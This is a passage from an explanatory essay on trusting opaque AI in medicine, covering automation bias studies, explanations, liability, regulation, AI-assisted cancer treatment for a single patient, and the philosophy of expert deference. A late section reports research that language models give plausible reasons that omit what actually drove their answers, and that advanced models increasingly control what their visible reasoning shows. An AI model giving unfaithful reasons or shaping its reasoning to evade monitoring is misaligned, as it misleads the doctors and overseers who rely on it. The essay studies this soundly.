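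Two of the nine doctors never changed a decision about lung cancer. One wrote that trials had found no benefit from raising the dose, so "it's hard to have any confidence in these recommendations". This doctor was willing to follow advice about liver cancer, and lowered one patient's dose from 7 grays per session to 4 when the program recommended 4.2. Explaining how the program worked would not have answered the doctor's objection, which was to the higher dose. The other doctor gave the program the highest possible trust score for every patient but still changed nothing. Asking doctors whether they trust a program may therefore be a poor way to predict whether they will follow its advice.

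When doctors changed a dose, they mostly moved towards the program's recommendation. Niraula and colleagues take this as a sign of the program's influence, but some of the pattern could appear even if doctors ignored the advice. Suppose a doctor who usually gives 2 grays happens to pick 3 the first time. On a second look, the doctor will probably pick a lower dose, and the program will probably recommend less than 3 too. Like the Australian trial of the prostate test, the study had no comparison group of doctors who reconsidered without the advice.

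It is also hard to tell whether the new decisions were better. Each past patient had received only one course of treatment, so nobody knows what another dose would have done. The researchers scored each decision with a formula:

score = TCP × (1 − NTCP)

TCP is the chance of controlling the tumour, and NTCP is the chance of harming healthy tissue. The score multiplies the chance of control by the chance of avoiding harm, so a dose with an 80% chance of control and a 10% chance of harm would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Among the decisions that doctors changed, the average score rose by only about 0.001 for lung cancer and 0.006 for liver cancer. ARCliDS supplied both estimates, so if they were wrong, doctors could score higher by making the same mistake. The doctors also agreed with one another slightly more after seeing the advice, but they could have done so by following the same bad advice.

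A few doctors rejected the recommended dose and used the graph to choose one with a lower risk of harm. Others were suspicious because the predicted risk of harm in lung patients barely rose over a wide range of doses. They didn't need to understand the network to see that this conflicted with what they knew about radiation.

### Refusing good advice and following bad advice

A doctor can fail a patient by refusing good advice or by following bad advice, and making doctors more trusting tends to reduce the first error but increase the second. Researchers couldn't count either error in the radiotherapy studies because nobody knew which plan or dose was best. They can count both in diagnosis experiments by using cases with known answers.

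In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions before and after seeing the answers of a program called CORA. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician resisted its answer 64.6% of the time and gave in the other 35.4%. The net gain in correct answers is therefore:

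0.643 × A − 0.354 × B

A is the number of questions that only CORA got right, and B is the number that only the physician got right. If physicians are equally willing to change their minds with either program, they end up with about nine more correct answers with a good one (A is 20 and B is 10) and about one fewer with a poor one (A is 10 and B is 20).

Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead even experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after being shown suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and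 45.5%. The product was simulated and unusually error-prone, so these figures don't show how often such mistakes happen in hospitals.

Teaching doctors about AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan, whose 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, but some got error-free suggestions and others got ones with serious errors added. The physician Patel reports in a newsletter that average scores were 84.9% with the error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. Part of this gap may come from missing out on good advice, and because no group worked without ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

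### Whether explanations help doctors reject wrong advice

Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports on an American experiment, run in 2022 and 2023, that tested whether doctors can spot a bad recommendation more easily if they see why a program made it. The 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, and were right about 73% of the time on their own. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it came with a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

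The researchers also built models with deliberate faults. One predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Faulty models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heatmaps didn't help them regain it. These heatmaps are a kind of saliency map, so the weakness Rudin described may be part of the reason. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, points out that a clinician has to understand what the explanation conveys as well as the explanation itself.

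Explanations in words might work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked alone, and the others got one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

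Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it 30% of the time. Those who got little or no explanation followed it 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether any explanation given was correct. Radiologists who saw the list followed a wrong first choice at least 63% of the time. The reasoning also made radiologists somewhat more likely to follow correct advice. But GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it set out its reasoning and about 15 when it didn't, so some of the benefit came from better advice. When the researchers used only cases where all three forms were equally right or wrong, the advantage of the reasoning was no longer significant.

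Other recent experiments found much the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who thought the citations provided with CORA's answers supported an answer were more likely to accept it when it was right, but less likely to resist it when it was wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians a model's reasoning did not reduce the harm from its misleading answers.

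There is some evidence on the other side. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* mentions a study in which clinicians were better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice when they had explanations. But an overall score can improve even if people reject no more wrong advice than before, as happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) also reports that experienced physicians resist wrong advice better than lay people do. On balance, explanations seem to make people follow advice more often, which helps if the advice is usually right, but they are not a reliable way to catch mistakes.

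A plain warning may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six cases, and three of its recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation by three other language models. These physicians scored significantly higher than the others. The trial can't separate the effects of the two warnings, and the other models could make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. But a hospital could give a similar warning about a model that nobody can explain, if the hospital had an independent way to judge each recommendation.

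### Whether a doctor can answer for advice that nobody can check

Doctors are usually responsible for the treatments they prescribe, even if someone else suggested them. Critics of opaque models argue that holding doctors responsible is unfair or meaningless if they can't examine the reasons for a recommendation. The philosopher Luciano Floridi wants explicability to be a basic principle of medical ethics for AI, alongside respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Blackman and Veerapen treat Floridi as the leading figure on the opposite side from Alex John London.

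Blackman and Veerapen argue that a doctor who uses an opaque model can still exercise due diligence, and they compare such models with clinical guidelines. A doctor can responsibly follow a model after reading how researchers tested it, just as a doctor can responsibly follow a guideline without redoing the statistics behind it. But a guideline usually states which patients it applies to and why, so a doctor can see when a patient is an exception, whereas with an opaque model the doctor has to guess.

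They also complain that many critics write as if the program made the decision alone, when a doctor actually considers its advice along with everything else. That is true of the oncologists in Toronto, who had another plan to choose from and could inspect both. It may be less true of a tired doctor with one recommendation and no easy way to check it. The mammogram experiment suggests that a person can be formally in charge and still accept most of a machine's mistakes.

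Participants in the focus groups in *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* disagreed about how much unexplained advice differs from ordinary practice. Some said clinicians working without AI rely on information they can explain and take full responsibility for the results. Others said, much as London does, that decisions made without AI aren't always fully explainable either, and thought a highly accurate but unexplained answer might sometimes be preferable.

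It seems fairest to hold people responsible for what they can check. An oncologist who approves a plan that overdoses the bladder should answer for it, because the dose map shows the overdose. If a man with a negative label from Artera's test later develops distant tumours, his doctor should have to show that the patient resembled the men in the trial and knew what the label meant. But if the software misread the patient's slide, the doctor couldn't have discovered the error, so the company that sold the test or the hospital that chose it should be responsible. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, advises settling whether the vendor, institution or clinician is accountable before anyone uses a tool. Otherwise the doctor may get the blame just for signing last.

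### What patients need to know

Informed consent normally means that a patient understands the likely benefits and harms of a treatment and the alternatives to it. Blackman and Veerapen describe a dispute over whether consent also requires understanding how the recommendation was made. Chan's argument that doctors owe patients an explanation implies that it often does. But few patients understand how a human planner chooses beam angles, and their consent to radiotherapy is still generally considered valid.

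In the brain tumour study, the hospital's ethics board approved the project as a way of improving care and didn't require consent from patients or their families. This seems defensible, since an oncologist compared every machine-made plan with at least one human plan and the chosen plan went through the usual checks. Going without consent would be much harder to defend if a program had changed which treatment patients got. A man deciding whether to go without hormone therapy because of a label should at least know that the label came from software, how men with that label fared in the trial, and that nobody can say what in his biopsy produced it.

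Many patients may care more about accuracy than about explanations. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* reports a 2023 survey experiment in which Americans imagined that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea and chose between a human specialist and a clinic that used AI. Just over half (52.9%) preferred the specialist. People were more likely to choose AI if their doctor told them it had proved more accurate, but a promise that the doctor would explain the AI's advice made no significant difference. The choices were hypothetical and concerned diagnosis rather than treatment. Even if most patients don't want an explanation, a doctor still owes an honest answer to those who ask for one.

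### American and European law

A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors from FDA regulation. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. According to Malcom and Smith, the FDA wants the logic of AI models to be clear enough for clinicians to review. In its guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, the FDA asks developers to describe in plain language how the software works, what data it draws on and how well it did in testing. With the revision, the FDA also became more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one would be medically appropriate.

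Software that analyses medical images, such as Artera's, can't have the exemption, however well its makers explain it. The condition matters more for programs that work from ordinary records. The makers of a pneumonia model that doctors can read as a set of graphs could reasonably argue that it meets the condition, but this would be hard to argue for a neural network trained on the same records.

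A program that fails the condition is still allowed, but its maker has to meet the FDA's rules for medical devices, which can include showing that it is safe and effective. American law therefore exempts some software from this scrutiny because doctors can check its reasoning for themselves. That looks risky, because in the experiments on explanations, doctors who could see a program's reasons often followed its wrong advice anyway. The asthma rule was easy to read, and a busy doctor might still have acted on it. It would be safer to require evidence of how doctors perform with the software, including when it is wrong, whether or not they can read its reasons.

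The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs approval from an outside body, which covers most software that guides treatment. Makers must design these systems so that users can interpret the output and use it properly, and must tell users about the system's accuracy and known risks. A person must be able to oversee the system and override it, and the act specifically mentions the danger of relying on it too much. These rules don't clearly require a maker to explain why a neural network gave a particular patient a particular result.

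The act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with AI, but only for a separate list of uses, such as credit scoring and emergency triage, which does not cover medical devices in general. A European patient could therefore have a clearer right to know why a bank's software counted against their loan application than why a hospital's software proposed a dose of radiation. The duties for AI in medical devices were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

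## Cancer treatments put together with AI for a single patient

An oncologist who approves a machine-made radiotherapy plan can inspect it and rely on decades of radiotherapy trials. Some cancer patients have run out of treatments backed by such trials, and a few people have used AI to help put together new ones for a single patient. The two well-known patients are Sid Sijbrandij, a Dutch software entrepreneur with bone cancer who has published an unusual amount of data about his case, and Rosie, a dog in Sydney.

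### Sid Sijbrandij's bone cancer

In November 2022 doctors found a six-centimetre tumour growing from one of Sijbrandij's vertebrae. It was osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that fewer than 1,000 Americans get each year. He was in his forties and ran GitLab, a software company he had co-founded. Surgeons removed the tumour, and he had radiation and chemotherapy so harsh that he needed four blood transfusions. In 2024 the cancer came back. His oncologist had no more treatments to recommend, and Sijbrandij could not find a clinical trial that would take him.

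Sijbrandij stepped down as chief executive and hired a team, led by the geneticist Jacob Stern, to work on his treatment. The Century of Biology's *Going Founder Mode On Cancer*, a profile by the investor Elliot Hershberg, describes how they ordered every test they could get, as often as they could. Doctors normally order a test only if they know what they would do with the result. Anyone can now download the data from the Rare Cancer Research Foundation's *Sid Sijbrandij's osteosarcoma dataset*. The data include DNA sequences, gene activity in single cells, scans and blood tests for traces of the tumour.

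Sijbrandij's treatment changed when his tumour was found to make unusually large amounts of FAP, a protein typical of fibroblasts, the cells that help wounds to heal. A doctor in Germany was offering an experimental drug that attaches to FAP and carries a radioactive atom, so that most of the radiation reaches the tumour. A scan with a tracer version of the drug showed that it collected in the tumour, and Sijbrandij had the treatment twice.

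He was also having several treatments meant to make his immune system attack the cancer, including a vaccine based on mutated proteins in his tumour and checkpoint inhibitors, which stop tumours from holding back immune cells. After the radioactive drug, the tumour had shrunk by 20% and 60% of it was dead, and surgeons could remove most of what remained.

In August 2026, Sijbrandij wrote in *From “default dead” to living the future of cancer care* that scans and monthly blood tests had found no cancer for more than a year. He doesn't call himself cured. He has since had a second personalised vaccine, and his team is preparing engineered immune cells in case the cancer returns.

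This is a very good result for a cancer that usually kills within months of coming back. But surgery alone could explain why the first scans were clear, and his earlier remission also lasted at least a year. Similar drugs don't help everyone. *90Y-FAPI-46 Radiopharmaceutical Therapy in Sarcoma and Other Solid Tumors* (2026) reports on patients who had another radioactive drug aimed at FAP. One of them, a 22-year-old man with very advanced osteosarcoma, died of his cancer 24 days after starting that drug.

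### What AI contributed to his care

At an event recorded in OpenAI's *From Terminal to Turnaround* (2026), Stern said that in the summer of 2025 he gave ChatGPT a table showing how active each gene was in the tumour. It picked out B7-H3, a protein on the surface of many cancer cells, which the team now regards as a target for future treatment. Specialists were already pursuing B7-H3. OncLive's *Ris-Rez Improves PFS in Relapsed/Refractory Osteosarcoma* (2026) reports that in January 2025 the FDA gave special "breakthrough" status to a drug aimed at it in osteosarcoma. ChatGPT was useful because it led someone who wasn't a cancer specialist to a sensible target that specialists already knew about.

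The team later built a system of AI agents that can search the literature and run its own analyses. Stern asked it whether Sijbrandij's blood showed signs of a condition that can lead to leukaemia. The system chose what to look for, wrote the code and analysed data on about 600,000 cells in 30 minutes, at a cost of about $20. Stern said he wouldn't trust such a report without checking it. Specialists looked into the question in more depth and resolved the concern.

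People made the discoveries that mattered most. Computational biologists noticed the fibroblast genes, and one of the private medical services Sijbrandij had hired found the German treatment. He and his oncologist made the final decisions. AI mainly helped Stern learn enough about unfamiliar subjects to work with experts, for example by explaining what quality checks an mRNA vaccine needs. Each major choice had a biological reason, so this is not a case of a treatment that nobody can explain, although the evidence for some of the treatments was limited.

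### Rosie and the dispute over her vaccine

Paul Conyngham, a data analyst with no training in biology, learned in 2024 that his dog Rosie had mast cell cancer, a common skin cancer in dogs. Surgery and chemotherapy failed. Ma (2026) recounts in *An Australian tech entrepreneur used AI to help create the first-ever bespoke* that ChatGPT suggested immunotherapy and directed Conyngham to a genomics centre at the University of New South Wales. He paid the centre to sequence Rosie's DNA. He then used ChatGPT to look for mutated proteins that her immune system might recognise, and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, to predict their shapes.

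A laboratory at the university, led by the chemist Pall Thordarson, used his design to make an mRNA vaccine in less than two months. The vaccine carries instructions for making pieces of the mutated proteins, so that the immune system learns to attack cells that contain them. Rosie had her first injection in December 2025 and a booster in February. Most of her tumours shrank dramatically, but some didn't respond.

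Conyngham announced in August 2026 that Rosie had died, according to the Chinese news article *mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬！全球首个AI定制狗癌疫苗来了* (凤凰网, 2026). The article attributes her death to delays in making the next vaccine, but nobody can know whether another dose would have saved her. Conyngham has founded a company, Gamgee, to develop such vaccines for other dogs.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicised the story in the spring. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and science VP Kevin Weil hype AI-assisted dog cancer* reports an objection from Egan Peltan (not the Peltan of the vasopressin trial), who said there was no evidence that the AI-assisted work had helped Rosie. Rosie had also been taking a PD-1 inhibitor, a type of checkpoint inhibitor that doctors already use against cancer. Roberts's *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer* reports that Thordarson accepts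 that the effects of the two treatments are hard to separate.

Even if the vaccine helped, the choice of proteins may not have mattered. The cancer doctor Steven Lin told Roberts that Covid vaccines, which have nothing to do with cancer, can make tumours more sensitive to checkpoint inhibitors. To find out what AI had added, researchers would need to compare dogs given the PD-1 drug alone, the drug with an unrelated mRNA vaccine, and the drug with a personalised one. In Rosie's case, they could have checked whether the tumours that shrank carried the mutations the vaccine targeted and the others lacked them. That pattern would have been decent evidence that the vaccine's design mattered, though from only one dog.

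### What a single patient can show

Tumours like Sijbrandij's rarely shrink on their own, so it is reasonable to think that something he took worked. It is much harder to say what. Before the surgery he had six kinds of treatment: checkpoint inhibitors, a vaccine, a virus that attacks tumours, infusions of immune cells, a drug that stimulates such cells, and the radioactive drug. The number of ways to pick one or more of them is:

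2⁶ − 1 = 63

Any of these 63 combinations could be responsible. A trial that compared them all with one another and with no treatment would need 64 groups. With only 20 patients in each group, the trial would include 1,280 people, more than the number of Americans who get osteosarcoma in a year.

The tumour shrank after treatment with the radioactive drug, which the scan had shown to collect there. This suggests the drug helped, but immunotherapy can take months to work, so the earlier treatments may also have contributed. Sijbrandij's team also compared immune cells from the tumour before and after these treatments. T cells, which can kill cancer cells, rose from 19% of the immune cells to 89%.

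The higher percentage of T cells doesn't necessarily mean that they multiplied. Suppose a sample contains 19 T cells and 81 other immune cells. If the treatments killed 79 of the others and added no T cells, the share of T cells would rise to 19 out of 21, or about 90%. The team has other evidence that T cells multiplied, and suspects that the radioactive drug disrupted signals that had been holding them back. Sijbrandij calls these ideas speculative and says that nobody can be certain what caused his remission.

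People are also more likely to hear about patients who do well. Suppose 200 patients each try a different combination, none of the combinations works, and 2% of the patients have long remissions anyway. Four people would have a remarkable story, and the other 196 might never publish anything. *Osteosarcoma with cell-cycle and fibroblast growth factor genomic alterations* describes a patient whose cancer had repeatedly come back but was still under control after more than 51 months on drugs that a panel of specialists had matched to the tumour's mutations. Readers can't tell from that report, or from Sijbrandij's, how often the same approach fails.

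### Better evidence from very few patients

For some illnesses, doctors can run a proper experiment on one person. The patient takes a drug for a few weeks and a placebo for a few weeks, in random order, and repeats the pair several times without knowing which is which. If the drug does nothing, each pair has an even chance of favouring it. The chance that five pairs in a row do so is:

(½)⁵ = 1 ÷ 32, or about 3%

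This works well for long-lasting symptoms, such as chronic pain, and for drugs that wear off quickly. It can occasionally work in cancer too. The men in the adaptive therapy trial went on and off abiraterone, and their doctors could see their tumours respond each time. But Sijbrandij couldn't have reversed a vaccine or surgery, and stopping a treatment that was working might have killed him.

Laboratories can also grow small clumps of a patient's tumour cells, called organoids, and try drugs on them, as Sijbrandij's team did. If a drug is supposed to kill tumour cells directly but has no effect on the organoids, it is probably not worth the side effects. The test is less useful for immunotherapy, because organoids usually contain few or no immune cells. A cancer can also change after surgeons take the sample, so the results may no longer apply.

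The most convincing evidence comes from pooling many single cases that followed the same method. Merck and Moderna make their melanoma vaccine, intismeran, separately for each patient, based on the mutations in that person's tumour. EARA's *mRNA vaccine stops skin cancer from returning in patients* reports that they tested it in a randomised trial with more than 1,000 patients. *These Melanoma Patients Got a Vaccine Made for Their Own Tumors* (Cara, 2026) reports that after two years the cancer was substantially less likely to have returned in patients who had the vaccine with a standard immunotherapy drug than in those who had the drug alone.

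Almost every patient in that group had a different vaccine, so the trial tested a method of making vaccines rather than any single vaccine. Developers of such vaccines use software to predict which mutations the immune system will respond to. A trial like this could show that the method works even if nobody could explain the software's choices, but a new patient couldn't know whether their own vaccine would work.

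Sijbrandij's team had no fixed method to test, because they changed course as new data came in. But researchers could randomly assign patients whose cancer has returned either to a team that works this way or to the best ordinary care, then compare how long they live. Researchers can run randomised trials even for rare cancers. The B7-H3 drug that OncLive describes went through one with 122 osteosarcoma patients in China. Half of those who got the drug went at least 5.5 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 1.4 months on chemotherapy.

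### The FDA's plausible mechanism route

In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave KJ, a baby with a rare metabolic disease, a gene-editing therapy designed for his own mutation. They couldn't have found enough children with the same mutation for a trial. The FDA's leaders responded by proposing a "plausible mechanism" route to approval for such treatments.

Two FDA officials, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, set out the conditions for the agency's "plausible mechanism" pathway in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2025. Researchers must know the specific abnormality that causes the disease, and the treatment must act on it or on something close to it. They must know how the disease progresses without treatment. They must also confirm that the treatment reached its target and that the patient got better. If this works in several patients in a row, each with their own version of the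 treatment, the FDA could approve the underlying technology for other patients. The company would have to keep collecting data after approval.

In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance based on this idea. The guidance focuses on gene editing and RNA-based drugs for genetic diseases with a known cause. It doesn't change the law, so a company would still have to show that its treatment is safe and effective, but the FDA might accept different kinds of proof.

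The proposal makes sense for a disease like KJ's. If a child is ill because of one error in one gene, correcting the error is very likely to help, and doctors can measure whether it has. Cancer is far less predictable, because a tumour can have hundreds of mutations and keeps acquiring new ones. Surgeons and oncologists have also been badly wrong about cancer before, as with radical mastectomy. A known mechanism is therefore weaker evidence for Sijbrandij's treatments than for KJ's.

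The FDA can let a single patient use an unapproved drug if they have no good alternative. The Century of Biology reports that Sijbrandij got five experimental drugs this way, and that the agency accepted each application within 48 hours. The agency let him take the risk without deciding that the drugs worked.

### Why an unexplained treatment has the least support here

Doctors can manage without knowing a treatment's mechanism if a large randomised trial has shown that it works, but when only one patient will ever receive the treatment, most of the evidence for it comes from the mechanism.

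Sijbrandij's engineered immune cells show how much it can matter to know what a treatment attacks. His team planned to make the cells attack any cell with B7-H3 on its surface. First he flew to Beijing for a scan that shows where B7-H3 is in the body. His liver showed up three and a half times as strongly as in the 20 people scanned before him, so the engineered cells might have destroyed it. The designer changed them to kill only cells with both B7-H3 and FAP, which the liver has very little of. Nobody would have thought to do the scan without knowing what the engineered cells were supposed to attack.

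The team used similar reasoning to combine drugs, for example by avoiding pairs that both damage the kidneys. At the OpenAI event, Sijbrandij said that this makes randomised trials of every combination unnecessary. He is partly right, since nobody could run all those trials and he didn't have time to wait for them. But drugs can interact unexpectedly, and knowing that two drugs harm different organs doesn't show that either will help.

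Suppose instead that a model had recommended three drugs for him to take together and nobody could explain why. His doctors could have looked up each drug's side effects, but they wouldn't have known what to scan for beforehand or how to check afterwards whether the drugs had done what they were meant to. If he had got worse, they would have had little idea what to change.

Chan would let a desperate patient accept such a recommendation, but the treatment can take time and strength that even a dying patient needs for a better option. It would be wiser to test the proposal in a laboratory first, as Google and Yale did with silmitasertib, or to ask how earlier patients fared on the same model's advice.

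### Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

Unlike Artera's software, a language model such as ChatGPT will give reasons if a doctor asks for them. If it recommends the German drug and writes that the tumour makes a lot of FAP, the doctor can check that with a scan. A high FAP level would count in favour of the drug even if the model arrived at the recommendation in some other way.

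But the model may not mention everything that influenced its recommendation. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. A model that advises on cancer might similarly recommend a drug because it came first in the patient's notes, but give a biological reason instead. Researchers have published so much about cancer that a model could probably make a plausible case for almost any drug.

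Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that may not reveal much either. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute studied how to oversee AI systems in general, but the same problem would arise in a hospital, where a doctor might read a careful page of reasoning that had little to do with how the model chose the drug.

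Researchers can't yet settle the matter by looking inside the model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) writes that it has proven difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, and that Anthropic's team is turning to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team is making progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. It already uses some of them for monitoring, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

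A doctor can still test a model's stated reason without looking inside the model. If the stated reason for choosing a drug is the patient's FAP level, the doctor can run the model again on the same record with a normal FAP level. If it still recommends the drug but gives a different reason, FAP probably wasn't decisive. The doctor could also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the drugs in the notes. Each test would need repeating because a model's answers can vary. If the recommendation changed only when the FAP level did, the doctor would have good reason to think FAP had influenced it, but the model could still be wrong about whether the drug would help.

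## Taking a machine's word as one takes an expert's

Even if a doctor establishes that a high FAP level influenced a model's advice, most patients can't judge whether that is a good reason to take the drug. They can't judge a human oncologist's reasons either, yet nobody thinks them foolish for following an oncologist's advice. Some defenders of opaque models argue that people may accept a machine's conclusion in much the same way. Much of the theory behind this argument comes from philosophers writing about human experts or about a computer's role in a mathematical proof.

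### Relying on reasons one can't assess

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts from things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could look into any one of them, but he doesn't have time to look into them all. He argues that such a belief can still be rational if the person holding it has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. A patient may have no evidence that a drug works, but may know that an oncologist has trained for years and studied the question. Hardwig thinks this is enough even if the patient could never learn to judge the oncologist's evidence. He argues that people who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs.

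The patient's reasons show only that the oncologist knows the subject. In Hardwig's view, they add nothing to the case for the drug, so a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence.

Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it. So science already relies on results that no single person can fully explain. But each part of the physicists' work presumably had at least one person who could explain it, whereas nobody can explain what most parts of a large neural network contribute.

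### How a novice can choose an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) says Hardwig makes this trust sound blind. Goldman thinks a novice can often find reasons to trust one expert more than another, and lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, what those others think of the experts' ability, the experts' interests, and their track records.

A novice usually can't judge technical arguments, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other can't. The experts' financial interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a review of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with non-profit funding and 5% of those funded by drug companies. With an opaque model, the financial interest belongs to the company selling it, which often pays for the tests.

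Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence for deciding whether to trust them. Novices can check some expert claims because the claims are hard to make but easy to verify later. Few people could work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, a patient can see the result of a drug without learning any pharmacology, and a doctor who picks an effective one out of tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed.

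But a treatment's success is harder to see than an eclipse. A man whose prostate cancer never spreads has learned little about the advice he followed, because the cancer probably wouldn't have spread anyway. Goldman allows for this by saying that the patient should recover faster than untreated people do, but finding that out usually takes a trial.

Goldman also argues that experts with good records can vouch for the people they train. A model's good record is more doubtful evidence that its next version is reliable, because retraining can change a model unpredictably. The new version therefore needs its own tests.

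### Letting an authority's judgement replace one's own

Linda Zagzebski's account of when to defer to someone who knows better adapts Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, as Baril explains in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name. Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people do what they have reason to do more successfully by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement. Zagzebski argues that if someone conscientiously judges that believing an authority is more likely to give them a belief that survives their own careful reflection than relying on their own judgement, the authority's view should replace their other reasons rather than be added to them. She counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities of this kind, so an opaque model could presumably be one too.

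A calculation shows why replacing one's own view can be sensible. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, a doctor does so 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 44% of cases:

Model right, doctor wrong: 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%

Doctor right, model wrong: 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%

A doctor who always follows the model is right 80% of the time. A doctor who overrules it in a random quarter of their disagreements gains 3 points of accuracy and loses 8, and so is right 75% of the time. Overruling the model improves accuracy only if the doctor is right in more than half of those cases. That could well happen if the doctor overrules it only because of a factor the model does not include, such as a weak heart.

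So replacement suits a patient with no special knowledge better than it suits a doctor at the bedside. Other philosophers have found Zagzebski's rule too strict. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that discarding all of one's earlier reasons causes problems. *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) accepts that an authority's view should replace other reasons, but says she overlooks important differences between telling people what to do and telling them what is true. The dispute was still going on when *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) tried to bring some order to it.

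Zagzebski also holds that a person should be ready to believe the authority whichever answer it gives. This fits the prostate test, where a man might reasonably follow either label. But no doctor should give a hundred times the normal dose because a model recommends it, so some outputs should reduce our trust in the authority.

Raz also required that an authority base its orders on reasons that apply to the people who must follow them. The pneumonia models did not meet this condition. They predicted a low risk for asthma patients because past asthma patients had received intensive care, which patients sent home would not have had.

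Baril raises a different doubt, that for some people, understanding their own reasons on important matters may be part of living well, even if an authority would be right more often. Baril is thinking mainly of morality and religion, but choices about treatment often involve values too. A model might predict better than any doctor how much a drug will extend a patient's life, but it can't be an authority on whether the extra months are worth the side effects to that patient.

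### Simon says

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries match. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, more than any person could have checked by hand, and a computer took more than a month to check them.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko responded in 1979 with a story about Simon, a brilliant Martian mathematician. Simon first publishes ordinary proofs, but later says that some of his proofs are too long to print and that he has verified them himself. Other Martians can prove only some of these results, but they admire him so much that they accept them all, and "Simon says" becomes a recognised way of justifying a theorem. Tymoczko thought that believing a computer had the same structure as believing Simon. The difference is that the computer is a warranted authority, because people have good evidence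 that computers are reliable (related in Aberdein 2018, *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof*).

Simon's colleagues also had a little evidence, because they could confirm some of his results. But those were probably the easier ones, and a mathematician who is always right about easy theorems may be wrong about hard ones. Medical models raise the same problem if developers test them on questions with known answers and hospitals then use them on questions that nobody else can answer.

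### The reliabilist case for medical models

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended opaque medical models in 2021 with a version of reliabilism. They argue that doctors can be justified in believing a model's result if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can see how that process works. They also doubt that post hoc explanations would help, because these often come from a second opaque program, so a doctor who worries about the model should worry about the explanation too.

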